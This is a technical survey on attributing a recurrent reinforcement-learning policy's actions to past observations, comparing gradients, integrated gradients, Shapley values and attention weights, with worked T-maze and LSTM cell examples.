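# Tracing a recurrent policy's actions to past inputs: attribution methods and their faithfulness compared with attention

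## Recurrent policies, attention and what an attribution claims

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the function that maps its observations to an action, or to a probability for each available action. A recurrent policy also keeps a vector called the hidden state, which it updates with each new observation. Because the action depends on the hidden state, an old observation can still affect the current action. An attribution method scores each past observation by how much it mattered to one chosen action.

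### Why the present observation is not enough

The usual small example is the T-maze. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker trained an agent that starts at one end of a corridor, beside a sign showing which way the goal lies. It walks to a junction at the far end and turns north or south. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one a reward of -0.1. Each observation is three bits: 011 or 110 at the sign, 101 elsewhere in the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The junction observation is the same whichever way the goal lies, so a policy that uses only that observation can do no better than chance. A policy that reads a fixed window of recent observations also fails if the corridor is longer than the window.

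Environments like this are partially observable: an observation carries only part of the information in the underlying state. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, give the formal version. Write $x_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $r_t$ for the reward. Under partial observability,

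$$\Pr(x_{t+1}, r_t \mid x_t, a_t) \neq \Pr(x_{t+1}, r_t \mid x_t, a_t, \ldots, x_0, a_0),$$

which means that the history improves the prediction of what comes next, and a good policy has to depend on it.

The agent does not need the whole history, though. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) recall the classical result that the belief vector is enough for optimal decisions, in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. The belief vector holds the probability of each possible environment state, given everything the agent has observed and done. In the T-maze, leaving aside the agent's position, it reduces to the probability that the goal lies north. That probability is 0.5 before the agent reads the sign and 0 or 1 afterwards, and walking down the corridor does not change it. A recurrent policy learns some substitute for the belief vector, which it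 updates by $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and uses to choose the action.

A recurrent policy's hidden state can hold a lot of information that its current action doesn't use. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that observes two binary cues, a grasp side and a placement slot, then waits, grasps and places. While the robot waits, its action depends on neither cue, but it must remember both, which takes 2 bits. It needs 1 bit after the grasp and none after the placement. An attribution for the waiting action should therefore give the cues no weight, even though the hidden state stores both.

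In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent part of their agents at its random initial weights and trained only the layers around it. These agents recalled inputs over hundreds of steps and matched fully trained agents on most tasks. In one configuration, they had 331,778 trainable parameters instead of 1,119,746. A random recurrence stores inputs whether or not the policy uses them, so finding an old observation in the hidden state is weak evidence that the action depends on it.

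### Gated memory

Bakker's agent used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, that accumulates information beside the hidden state. In the form that Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) give in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, with the hidden state written $h_t$ and tanh as the activation function, one step is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
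z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{cell input}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell input is the candidate new content, and the input gate sets how much of it enters the cell state. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, so a value near 1 keeps nearly all of it. The output gate sets how much of the cell's content reaches the hidden state, which in turn affects the action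 and the next step's gates.

A single cell could solve the T-maze by storing the direction shown at the sign until the agent reaches the junction. At the sign, the input gate is open and the cell input is positive for north and negative for south. In the corridor, the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate near 1, so the value persists. At the junction, the output gate opens, and whether the stored value is positive or negative determines the turn. The forget gate has to be very close to 1 because the loss compounds at each step. Over 50 steps, a gate of 0.98 leaves 36% of the stored value and a gate of 0.9 leaves about half a percent. Bakker's networks, with three memory cells each, learned the task in all ten runs at every tested corridor length up to 50 and did gradually worse beyond that.

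In a product such as $i_t \odot z_t$, $i_t$ is the gate and $z_t$ is the signal, and an observation can act through either one. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the final reward in a small game where coins count only after the agent has picked up a moneybag. In the trained network, the moneybag opened the input gate of a coin counter. It strongly affected the prediction but never entered the counter as signal, so any attribution method that follows only the signal can miss its effect.

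The GRU (gated recurrent unit) does a similar job with no separate cell state. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, except that $u_t$ here stands for the update gate,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)\\
h_t &= (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate for the new hidden state. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate, and the update gate $u_t$ sets how much of the candidate replaces the old state. Both are sigmoids of the current observation and the previous hidden state. Writing and erasing are tied together here: whatever share of the candidate comes in, the same share of the old state goes out. An LSTM can add new content without dropping anything.

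### Unrolling the recurrence

A recurrent network looks like a loop, and most attribution methods send scores backward through a network that has no loops. The fix is to write the recurrence out over time:

$$h_T = f(f(\ldots f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2) \ldots, x_{T-1}), x_T).$$

A recurrent policy unrolled in time is a feed-forward network with one layer per time step. The layers share the same weights, and each receives a new observation. For a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, the network has 51 layers, with the sign as input to the first and the turn as output of the last. Because every past observation is an input to one graph with one output, an attribution method can propagate a score from the action back to each observation. Arras and colleagues make the same point about relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs by fixed rules and applies to any directed graph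 without cycles, including an LSTM unrolled in time.

Backpropagation sends the error signal back through the same graph, and learning is hard when the graph is long. In *Memo* (2025), a purely recurrent baseline could not keep a perfect score for three checkpoints in a row on a 10,000-step T-maze.

The unrolled graph contains the policy but not the environment. As Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) note in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, differentiating a policy with respect to its past observations therefore does not require differentiating the simulator. However, an agent's early actions change its later observations, and the graph treats those later observations as fixed data. Li and colleagues warn that a robot can store a cue in its own pose, for instance by leaning towards the side where it will later grasp. An attribution for the grasp would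 then point to recent readings of the arm's position and give little weight to the cue itself. It would describe the network correctly but give a misleading account of how the episode unfolded.

### Attention

Attention gives the past a shorter route to the present. An attention layer keeps a set of stored vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, computes a score $e_i$ for each, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted sum:

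$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i.$$

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to read as shares of importance. Researchers have argued at length over whether that reading is right.

Policies use attention in three places, and the weights refer to different things in each. A policy can attend over the stored hidden states of a recurrent network, as do the text classifiers that Bastings and Filippova (2020) discuss in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. A policy that plays from images can attend over regions of the current frame, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several agents with built-in attention units that do this. These weights show which parts of the image the layer reads, but by themselves they don't show which past inputs mattered.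 A transformer policy attends over its context, which is a window of past steps. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that early information in a recurrent network has to survive every update in between, while an attention-based memory reads any step in its window directly.

Attention weights are easiest to misread when the attention is over hidden states. The hidden state at step 30 of the corridor summarises steps 1 to 30, so a policy that puts a large weight on it may be using information from the road sign at step 1.

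Transformers have not displaced recurrent memory in reinforcement learning as they did in language. Zhao and colleagues describe the impact of transformers in this field as more modest and attribute this to the lack of recurrence and to the computation required for attention, which grows with the square of the sequence length.

### Three questions behind one number

An attribution assigns one number to each past observation, and people interpret that number in at least three ways. Sensitivity, which a gradient measures, is how much the action score would change if the observation changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the current score came from the observation, compared with a reference input that represents "nothing there". The removal effect is how much the score changes when the network runs again without the observation.

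Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from what they call saliency, the effect of an input on the prediction, and count removal as one way to measure saliency. Removal is worth treating separately because contribution and removal scores differ whenever the evidence is redundant. Some made-up scores for "turn north" show how large the difference can be. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are readings of a road sign, and the reference for each is 0.

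| Score and inputs | Sensitivity to $a$ | Contribution of $a$ | Effect of removing $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(3a)$, with $a = 1$ | 0.03 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| $\tanh(3(a+b))$, with $a = b = 1$ | 0.00007 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| $5a$, with $a = 0$ | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the sign determines the turn, but the tanh is saturated, so a small change to $a$ has almost no effect on the score. A gradient-based attribution would therefore rate the decisive observation as irrelevant. In the middle row, the agent has seen the same sign twice. Either observation alone would be enough, so removing one barely changes the score, and a test that removes one observation at a time would rate both as unimportant. Each contributes half if the shares must add up to the score and equal inputs must get equal shares. In the bottom row, the input is zero. Changing it would strongly affect the network's output,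 but it contributed nothing to this score.

The case in the bottom row is common in memory tasks. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a chain of T-mazes in which the cue is (1,0) or (0,1) at the start of each corridor and (0,0) afterwards. A policy may be highly sensitive to those zeros, because a cue appearing there might overwrite the one in memory, but that sensitivity does not explain why the policy turns the way it does.

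Removing an observation also requires putting something in its place. If Bakker's 011 is replaced with 000, the network receives an input that never occurs in the maze, so its reaction mixes the effect of losing the sign with the effect of seeing an unfamiliar input. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found a similar problem with trained policies. They measured sensitivity to past observations with derivatives, then checked the results by rebuilding the hidden state from only the last few observations. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task where the current observation is nearly sufficient, cutting the history to that single observation still hurt performance. They think the likely cause is that policies trained with a full history had never been run without one.

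### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful if it agrees with what the network computes, and plausible if it agrees with what a person expects. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to understand or repair a model needs faithfulness, since the model may not work the way a person would. Their position paper is about text models, but the argument applies to policies with little change.

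Whether an attribution is faithful also depends on the question it is used to answer. A correctly computed gradient measures sensitivity exactly, but it is unfaithful when presented as a measure of contribution, as the top row of the table shows.

A faithful attribution for a trained policy can look wrong. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory on games where the current frame contains everything relevant, so a correct estimate of future reward depends on that frame alone. The gradients of the agents' value estimates nevertheless spread over the whole past, including frames with no useful information. Gradients alone show only sensitivity, but adding noise to one past frame also changed the value estimates and preferred actions at later steps. The dependence on old frames was therefore in the networks and not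 an artifact of the gradient method.

The opposite mistake is to accept an account because it sounds sensible. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examines robot policies that learned from demonstrations to repeat a movement a given number of times. Their memory may track elapsed time, although counting repetitions is the more natural explanation. Because the demonstrations run at a steady pace, elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy on one task and 80% on another. After an idle interval, the policy overestimated its progress, as expected if it relied on time rather than a count. A faithful attribution for a policy that relies on time would put weight on the idle steps, and most people would assume that the method had failed.

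## Choosing the action score, the inputs and the reference

Before running an attribution method, a researcher must choose a number to explain, the inputs to score and a reference to compare them with. Different choices can give different scores for the same action of the same policy. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method depends on such assumptions and that a study should report them along with its scores.

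### A one-cell example

A memory with a single cell is small enough to work through by hand. At each step the policy reads two numbers: $s_t$, the content of a cue (positive for north, negative for south), and $m_t$, which is 1 if a cue is present and 0 if not. The cell works like an LSTM cell with its forget gate fixed at 0.9:

$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + i_t \tanh(s_t), \qquad i_t = \sigma(10\,m_t - 5), \qquad c_0 = 0.$$

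The marker $m$ acts only through the gate, and the content $s$ only through the signal. At step 1, $s = m = 1$. The gate opens to 0.993, the signal is 0.762, and the cell stores their product, 0.757. Both inputs are 0 for the next ten steps, so the cell adds nothing and its stored value shrinks by a tenth at each step, ending at $0.757 \times 0.9^{10} = 0.264$.

The final $c$ is the logit for north minus the logit for south. A softmax turns logits, the raw action scores, into probabilities, so a difference of 0.264 gives north a probability of 0.566. The cell needed both inputs at step 1, because the marker opens the gate and the content is what gets stored. Attribution methods differ in how they divide the 0.264 between the marker and the content.

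### Which number to explain

The obvious candidate is the logit of the chosen action. The trouble is that a softmax ignores anything added equally to all logits:

$$\frac{e^{z_N + t}}{e^{z_N + t} + e^{z_S + t}} = \frac{e^{z_N}}{e^{z_N} + e^{z_S}}.$$

Suppose the logits are 0.264 for north and 0 for south. Adding 2 to both leaves the probability of north at 0.566, but a method that divides the north logit among the inputs now has to account for 2.264. Gradients don't change, since the derivative of a constant is zero. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) points out that the added amount can also depend on the input, as long as it is the same for every output. Suppose the agent also reads its battery level, $b = 1$, and $2b$ is added to both original logits. The policy behaves as before, yet the battery contributes 2 of the 2.264 in the north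 logit, or 88%. The logit difference is 0.264 in every version, and the battery contributes nothing to it.

Lerma and Lucas altered a trained image classifier by taking the activations from one corner of its last pooling layer, multiplying them by ten and adding the result to every class score. The predictions stayed identical, but heatmaps computed from a single pre-softmax score moved to the top left of the image, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not move.

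Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state that, in general, $t$ can be any function of the input, so a single logit is meaningless on its own. Yet the logit gradients of ordinary trained classifiers usually highlight sensible parts of the image. They suggest this is because a logit also reflects how typical the input is of its class, and in their experiments, training a network to strengthen this link made its gradients more explanatory. If policies are similar, a single-logit attribution could look convincing and still have little to do with the choice between actions.

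The log-probability of the chosen action is also immune to the shift. Its gradient is a weighted mixture of logit differences:

$$\nabla \log p_a = \sum_b p_b \, \nabla (z_a - z_b).$$

Each alternative $b$ is weighted by its probability. When the policy gives its action a probability of 99%, the weights on all the alternatives add up to 0.01, and the gradient nearly vanishes. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives corresponding figures for a language model, where raising a word's probability from 99% to 99.9999% increases its logit by 9.22 but its log-probability by only 0.01.

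Plain probabilities are more erratic. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They trust the logit difference most. It is approximately the sum of the contributions of the network's components, so it is easy to split up, as *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) does for a small transformer. But it can rise either because the chosen action's logit rose or because its rival's fell, so they advise checking the two logits separately. Their advice comes from experience with language models, but the argument about the softmax doesn't depend on language.

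A logit difference also requires a rival action for comparison. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL*, a proposal for explaining recurring behaviour, that the rival determines which causes are relevant. "Why did the car overtake rather than stay in its lane?" and "why did it overtake rather than brake?" can have different answers. The action with the second-highest logit is a reasonable default, but the action somebody expected is often better for debugging. Rachum and colleagues measure the contrast as a difference in probabilities, which reintroduces the saturation problem. For a policy with continuous actions, the score can be one coordinate of the mean action, such as the steering angle.

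Attributing the value estimate, the network's prediction of future reward, is meant to identify which observations raised or lowered that prediction, rather than which ones influenced the choice of action. A threat that lowers the expected reward of every action equally can dominate this attribution without affecting the choice.

### Scoring every action

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute an attribution for every available action, so they don't have to pick a rival action. They then label each feature of the game with the action it supports most, so that food to the west of Pac-Man should get the label "west". These labels are counted as votes to predict the agent's action. One version gives one vote to every feature within a set distance of the agent, and another gives less weight to votes from more distant features.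 The agreement score is the share of frames in which the winning label matches the agent's actual action.

Occlusion replaces an input and records the change in output. On a simplified Pac-Man with four moves, the first version reached 66% agreement using occlusion, compared with 28% to 30% using three gradient methods. The gap was much smaller on image-based games. Occlusion scored 46% and plain gradients 44% on Breakout, while plain gradients led 38% to 34% on Space Invaders. For a Pac-Man agent with built-in attention, the best reconstruction reached 33%, still better than a reconstruction from the agent's attention weights.

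These results are weak evidence about memory. The agents for the image-based games contain an LSTM, but the vote includes only features of the current frame and so leaves out anything the agent remembers. The simplified Pac-Man network has no recurrence. Chen and colleagues explain its higher agreement by its better-defined features, but leaving memory out of the vote could also have lowered agreement for the other agents. The distance rule relies on the experimenters' knowledge of each game, so agreement depends on that rule as well as on the attribution. Chen and colleagues report that probabilities worked better than pre-softmax scores throughout, although their appendix describes the two as comparable for the gradient methods.

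### Which inputs get a score

Many recurrent agents receive their previous action and reward along with each observation. A method that scores only observations will miss information from those two inputs. Scoring them too can obscure where the information first came from. For example, if an agent turns its camera left after reading a sign, it can later recover the direction from its previous-action input, and the attribution may credit that input instead of the sign.

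The hidden state at the start of the analysed window is also an input. If the analysis covers only the last five steps of the cue example, the cell starts at 0.447, and $0.447 \times 0.9^5 = 0.264$, so the starting state accounts for the entire output and the five observations for none of it. Without a score for the starting state, the decision would seem to depend on nothing. A large score for the starting state means the window is too short. It is easy to shorten the window too much by accident, because training code for recurrent networks often cuts the graph after a fixed number of steps, and an attribution that reuses the code will stop at the same place.

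### What to compare the inputs with

Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the reference with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients, which averages gradients on the way from the reference to the input, gives each factor half of the credit if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), all of it goes to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changed. The cue example is also a product, of a gate and a signal, and it behaves the same way:

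| Reference at the cue step | Output with the reference | Left to explain | Inputs that can get credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cue: $s = 0, m = 0$ | 0 | 0.264 | $s$ and $m$ |
| blank cue: $s = 0, m = 1$ | 0 | 0.264 | $s$ |
| opposite cue: $s = -1, m = 1$ | -0.264 | 0.528 | $s$ |
| unmarked content: $s = 1, m = 0$ | 0.002 | 0.262 | $m$ |

All four rows are valid, but they address different questions. The first row addresses why the policy prefers north at all, and the third addresses why it prefers north to south given that there was a cue.

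The reference is usually all zeros, but whether zero represents an absent input depends on the encoding. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify digits and make identical predictions, one taking pixels from 0 to 1 and the other from -1 to 0. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients produced different attributions for the two, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. The attributions matched when the reference was a black image in both encodings. Chen and colleagues used an all-zero reference for their Pac-Man agents and acknowledged that it wasn't meaningful in the game.

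In Bakker's T-maze, the corridor reading 101 is a better reference than 000 because it is an uneventful observation, whereas 000 is impossible. Another option is the mean of the two sign readings, 011 and 110. This mean, (0.5, 1, 0.5), still marks the presence of a sign but gives no direction, like the blank cue in the table, and the agent never sees it either. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using values from a contrasting input instead of zeros or averages, since whatever the two inputs share then drops out. For a policy, the contrasting input could be the same episode with the opposite cue. This reference is realistic and isolates the direction, but it gives no credit to the middle bit, which marks the presence of a sign and is the same in both cues.

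### Adding up the scores

Most people want one score per time step, but an observation may have thousands of features. If the signed feature scores sum to the output minus its reference value, adding them within each step gives step scores with the same total. But opposite contributions cancel, so a frame in which one object contributes +0.5 and another -0.5 scores 0, the same as an empty frame. Adding absolute values gives that frame a score of 1, but the step scores no longer sum to the change in output, or show whether a frame raised or lowered it. Both sums are worth reporting.

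Averaging over episodes can cause the same problem. If the score is always north minus south, a north cue gets +0.264 and a south cue gets -0.264, so they cancel in the average and cues appear not to matter. Scoring the chosen action minus its rival keeps the sign consistent.

### Replay and rollout

An early observation can affect a later action through memory or, as with the leaning robot, through what the agent does and sees in the meantime. Replay feeds the policy a recorded observation sequence with one entry changed and keeps all later observations as they were. In a rollout, the policy acts on the changed observation and the environment responds. If $y_t = F(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$ is the action score and everything is differentiable, the two are related by

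$$\frac{d y_t}{d x_k} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k} + \sum_{j=k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{d x_j}{d x_k}.$$

The first term is the replay effect. The sum adds the effect through changed later observations, and its last factor depends on the environment. In a T-maze where the agent walks down the corridor the same way whatever the sign shows, that factor is zero and replay measures the full effect. For the leaning robot, most of the effect could be in the sum. With discrete actions the derivative isn't useful, and an experimenter has to run the environment twice with the same random numbers instead.

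Even then, separating the two effects takes some care. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study a changed action instead of a changed observation. In their simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant fail to cure a patient with sepsis. Had the clinician overridden the AI at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% probability of success. The part of this effect that passes through later decisions and the part that remains with those decisions fixed need not add up to the whole, since a later treatment may help only if the patient's condition has also changed. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore measure the part through the patient's state by starting from the fully changed scenario and computing how much of the effect is lost if that state doesn't respond to the override. In this case,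 45.6% of the effect went through later decisions and 54.4% through the patient's state.

Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, separate two similar routes for the gradients that train a policy. Take a physical state $q_j$ that depends on earlier actions, a memory entry $n_j = w q_j$ and a later action $a_t = u n_j$. The derivative with respect to the weight $w$, through the memory entry, has two terms:

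$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial n_j}\frac{d n_j}{d w} = u\,q_j + u\,w\,\frac{d q_j}{d w}.$$

The first term, called representation credit, adjusts how the network writes its memory. The second, closed-loop credit, runs back through the physical state to the earlier actions that produced it. They trained small transformer policies to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path for 32 steps, blocking one or both terms without changing the forward computation. When the policy could observe the quadrotor's velocity exactly, blocking either term or both changed the final error by at most 0.3% on average. When the velocity was hidden, blocking representation credit raised the error by 26% and blocking closed-loop credit raised it by 15%. In a second set of 16 runs the increases were 20% and 19%, so it is uncertain which term matters more.

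Also weakening the gradient slightly at each physical step made closed-loop credit stop mattering, while representation credit still mattered. In 14 of 16 new runs, the harm from blocking closed-loop credit fell by more than the harm from blocking representation credit. This did not generalise to the other systems tested. In a fixed-wing aircraft, blocking closed-loop credit alone did almost no harm even before the gradient was weakened, and training on a cart-pole was too unstable to compare the two routes.

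The split between routes applies to attribution, but the percentages don't, because they measure error after retraining and the derivatives are with respect to weights instead of observations. Closed-loop credit leaves the memory through a stored observation and continues into the environment, which is where a replay attribution stops. The results are also a reason not to rank routes by gradient size. In one condition with slightly noisy velocity, the gradient through the representation route was 1.74 times as large as the full gradient (the routes partly cancel), yet blocking it did not increase the error. For an attribution, the safer check is to change the early observation once under replay and once in a rollout, and compare the actions that follow.

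## Gradients through a gated recurrence

One backward pass through the unrolled network computes the gradient of the action score with respect to every past observation, so gradients take the least compute of any attribution method. But an old observation affects the action through many updates of the hidden state, and its gradient depends on all of them.

### A product of Jacobians

Let $y$ be the action score at step $T$, for example the logit difference between the chosen action and its rival. In a simple recurrent network, the observation $k$ steps earlier changes the hidden state $h_{T-k}$, which changes the next hidden state, and so on up to $h_T$. The chain rule multiplies these effects:

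$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{T-k}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{T-k+1}}{\partial h_{T-k}}\,\frac{\partial h_{T-k}}{\partial x_{T-k}}.$$

Each of the $k$ factors linking one hidden state to the next is a Jacobian, a matrix of the derivatives of each entry of the new state with respect to each entry of the old one. If each Jacobian shrinks a change to 0.9 of its size, 0.35 of the change is left after 10 steps and about 0.00003 after 100. If each one multiplies the change by 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use derivatives of this kind to build Temporal Range, their proposed measure of how far back a policy uses its inputs.

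### The direct path and the paths through the gates

In an LSTM, the old cell state affects the new one directly, through the forget gate, and indirectly, through the hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}(f_t)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\left[\mathrm{diag}(c_{t-1})\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \mathrm{diag}(z_t)\frac{\partial i_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \mathrm{diag}(i_t)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\right]\frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial c_{t-1}}}_{\text{through the hidden state}}.$$

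Here $\mathrm{diag}(f_t)$ is the matrix with the entries of $f_t$ on its diagonal. Keeping only the direct term at each step leaves a product of forget gates:

$$\left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial c_{T-k}}\right|_{\text{direct}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T} \odot o_T \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_T) \odot f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{T-k+1}.$$

In a GRU, $1-u_t$ takes the place of the forget gate. Along this path, the stored value and the gradient shrink by the same product of $1-u_t$ factors, so a shrinking gradient reflects how much of the stored value has been lost.

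The gradient along paths through the gates is scaled by the sigmoid's slope, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 when a gate is half open and about 0.007 when it is at 0.993. A cell that holds a value steadily has gates near 0 or 1, so little gradient flows along those paths.

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, measured how a trained network divides its gradient among such paths. In a two-layer LSTM, they studied how the subject's number affects the choice between the singular and plural forms of a later verb. The same path had the most influence in every type of sentence. It enters memory as cell input, moves to the second layer and stays in that layer's cell state until the verb. When the verb immediately followed the subject, this path carried 47% of the positive attribution for singular subjects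 and 33% for plural ones. In the longest sentences, where 41,561 paths connected the two words, its share was 7% or 3%.

Lu and colleagues then replaced the activations along the path with their averages. On sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, accuracy fell from 87% to 51%, about chance. This replacement also cut every other path that begins with the same units, so the drop overstates the path's importance. When they kept this path and averaged everything else, accuracy was 70%. The direct path is therefore enough for much of the behaviour, even where its share of the gradient is small. The sentences were short, though, and Lu and colleagues expect that share to shrink further in longer ones.

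### Gradient times input

For a plain gradient attribution, the researcher replays the recorded observations, picks the action score and backpropagates from it to each observation. The size of the gradient at a step is that step's attribution. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, or by its difference from the reference if the reference isn't zero, and adds up the products within the step. Both methods need one forward and one backward pass. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that replacing the observations one by one takes a forward pass for each one.

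In the cue example, the score is the final cell state, 0.264, and the two inputs that matter are the content $s$ and the marker $m$ at step 1. Their gradients are

$$\frac{\partial c_{11}}{\partial s_1} = 0.9^{10}\, i_1\,(1-\tanh^2 s_1) = 0.3487 \times 0.9933 \times 0.4200 \approx 0.145,$$

$$\frac{\partial c_{11}}{\partial m_1} = 0.9^{10}\,\tanh(s_1) \times 10\, i_1(1-i_1) = 0.3487 \times 0.7616 \times 0.0665 \approx 0.018.$$

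Both inputs equal 1, so these numbers are also the gradient-times-input scores. They add up to 0.163, 38% short of 0.264. The marker's score is about an eighth of the content's, although removing either input would eliminate nearly all of the output.

The shortfall comes from saturation, as in the $\tanh(3a)$ example, because a gradient uses only the slope at the endpoint. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the tanh rises with an average slope of 0.76, but its slope at $s=1$ is only 0.42. The gate saturates more, with an average slope of 0.99 between $m=0$ and $m=1$ but a slope of only 0.066 at $m=1$.

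A stronger cue increases the shortfall. With $s=3$ instead of 1, the final cell state rises from 0.264 to 0.345, yet the content's score falls from 0.145 to 0.010. Someone comparing the scores from the two episodes would conclude that the agent had relied less on the stronger cue.

Gradient times input can also produce scores that add up to more than the output. For the product $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), each input gets a score of 1, so the total is 2 although the output is 1. An LSTM multiplies gates and signals at every step, so overestimates and underestimates can occur in the same network and partly cancel.

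### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation. With the reference written $x'$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference, at $\alpha=0$, to the actual input, at $\alpha=1$. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the plain gradient uses only the endpoint $\alpha=1$, where the output may already be flat. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integrated scores add up to $y(x) - y(x')$, a property called completeness. For a recurrent policy, the procedure is:

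1. Choose a reference for every observation in the window, and for the starting hidden state if it is to get a score too.
2. Build $n$ sequences between the reference and the recording, moving every observation the same fraction $\alpha$ of the way.
3. Run the policy on each sequence and compute the gradients of the same action score.
4. Average the gradients and multiply them by the change from the reference to the recorded value.
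5. Compare the sum of the scores with $y(x)-y(x')$, and increase $n$ if they differ by more than a few percent.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 sequences usually brought the sum within 5%, but an LSTM translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because it was so nonlinear. In the cue example with a no-cue reference, the sum is 0.352 with 2 sequences, 0.278 with 5 and 0.268 with 20. The marker's gradient is 0.40 halfway along the path, where the gate is half open, and 0.018 at the end.

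| Cue and method | Content $s$ | Marker $m$ | Sum | Output to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=1$, gradient times input | 0.145 | 0.018 | 0.163 | 0.264 |
| $s=1$, integrated gradients | 0.108 | 0.156 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| $s=3$, gradient times input | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.345 |
| $s=3$, integrated gradients | 0.049 | 0.296 | 0.345 | 0.345 |

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. In the last row, the content gets only 0.049 because the tanh has almost reached its ceiling by the time the gate opens. Most of the increase in output then happens while the gate is opening, so the marker gets the credit for it. Shapley values are instead computed by switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all the orders. For the cue with $s=1$, they give the content 0.133 and the marker 0.131. Sundararajan and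 colleagues compare the two methods on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and Shapley values give each input half. They call the choice between the methods somewhat subjective.

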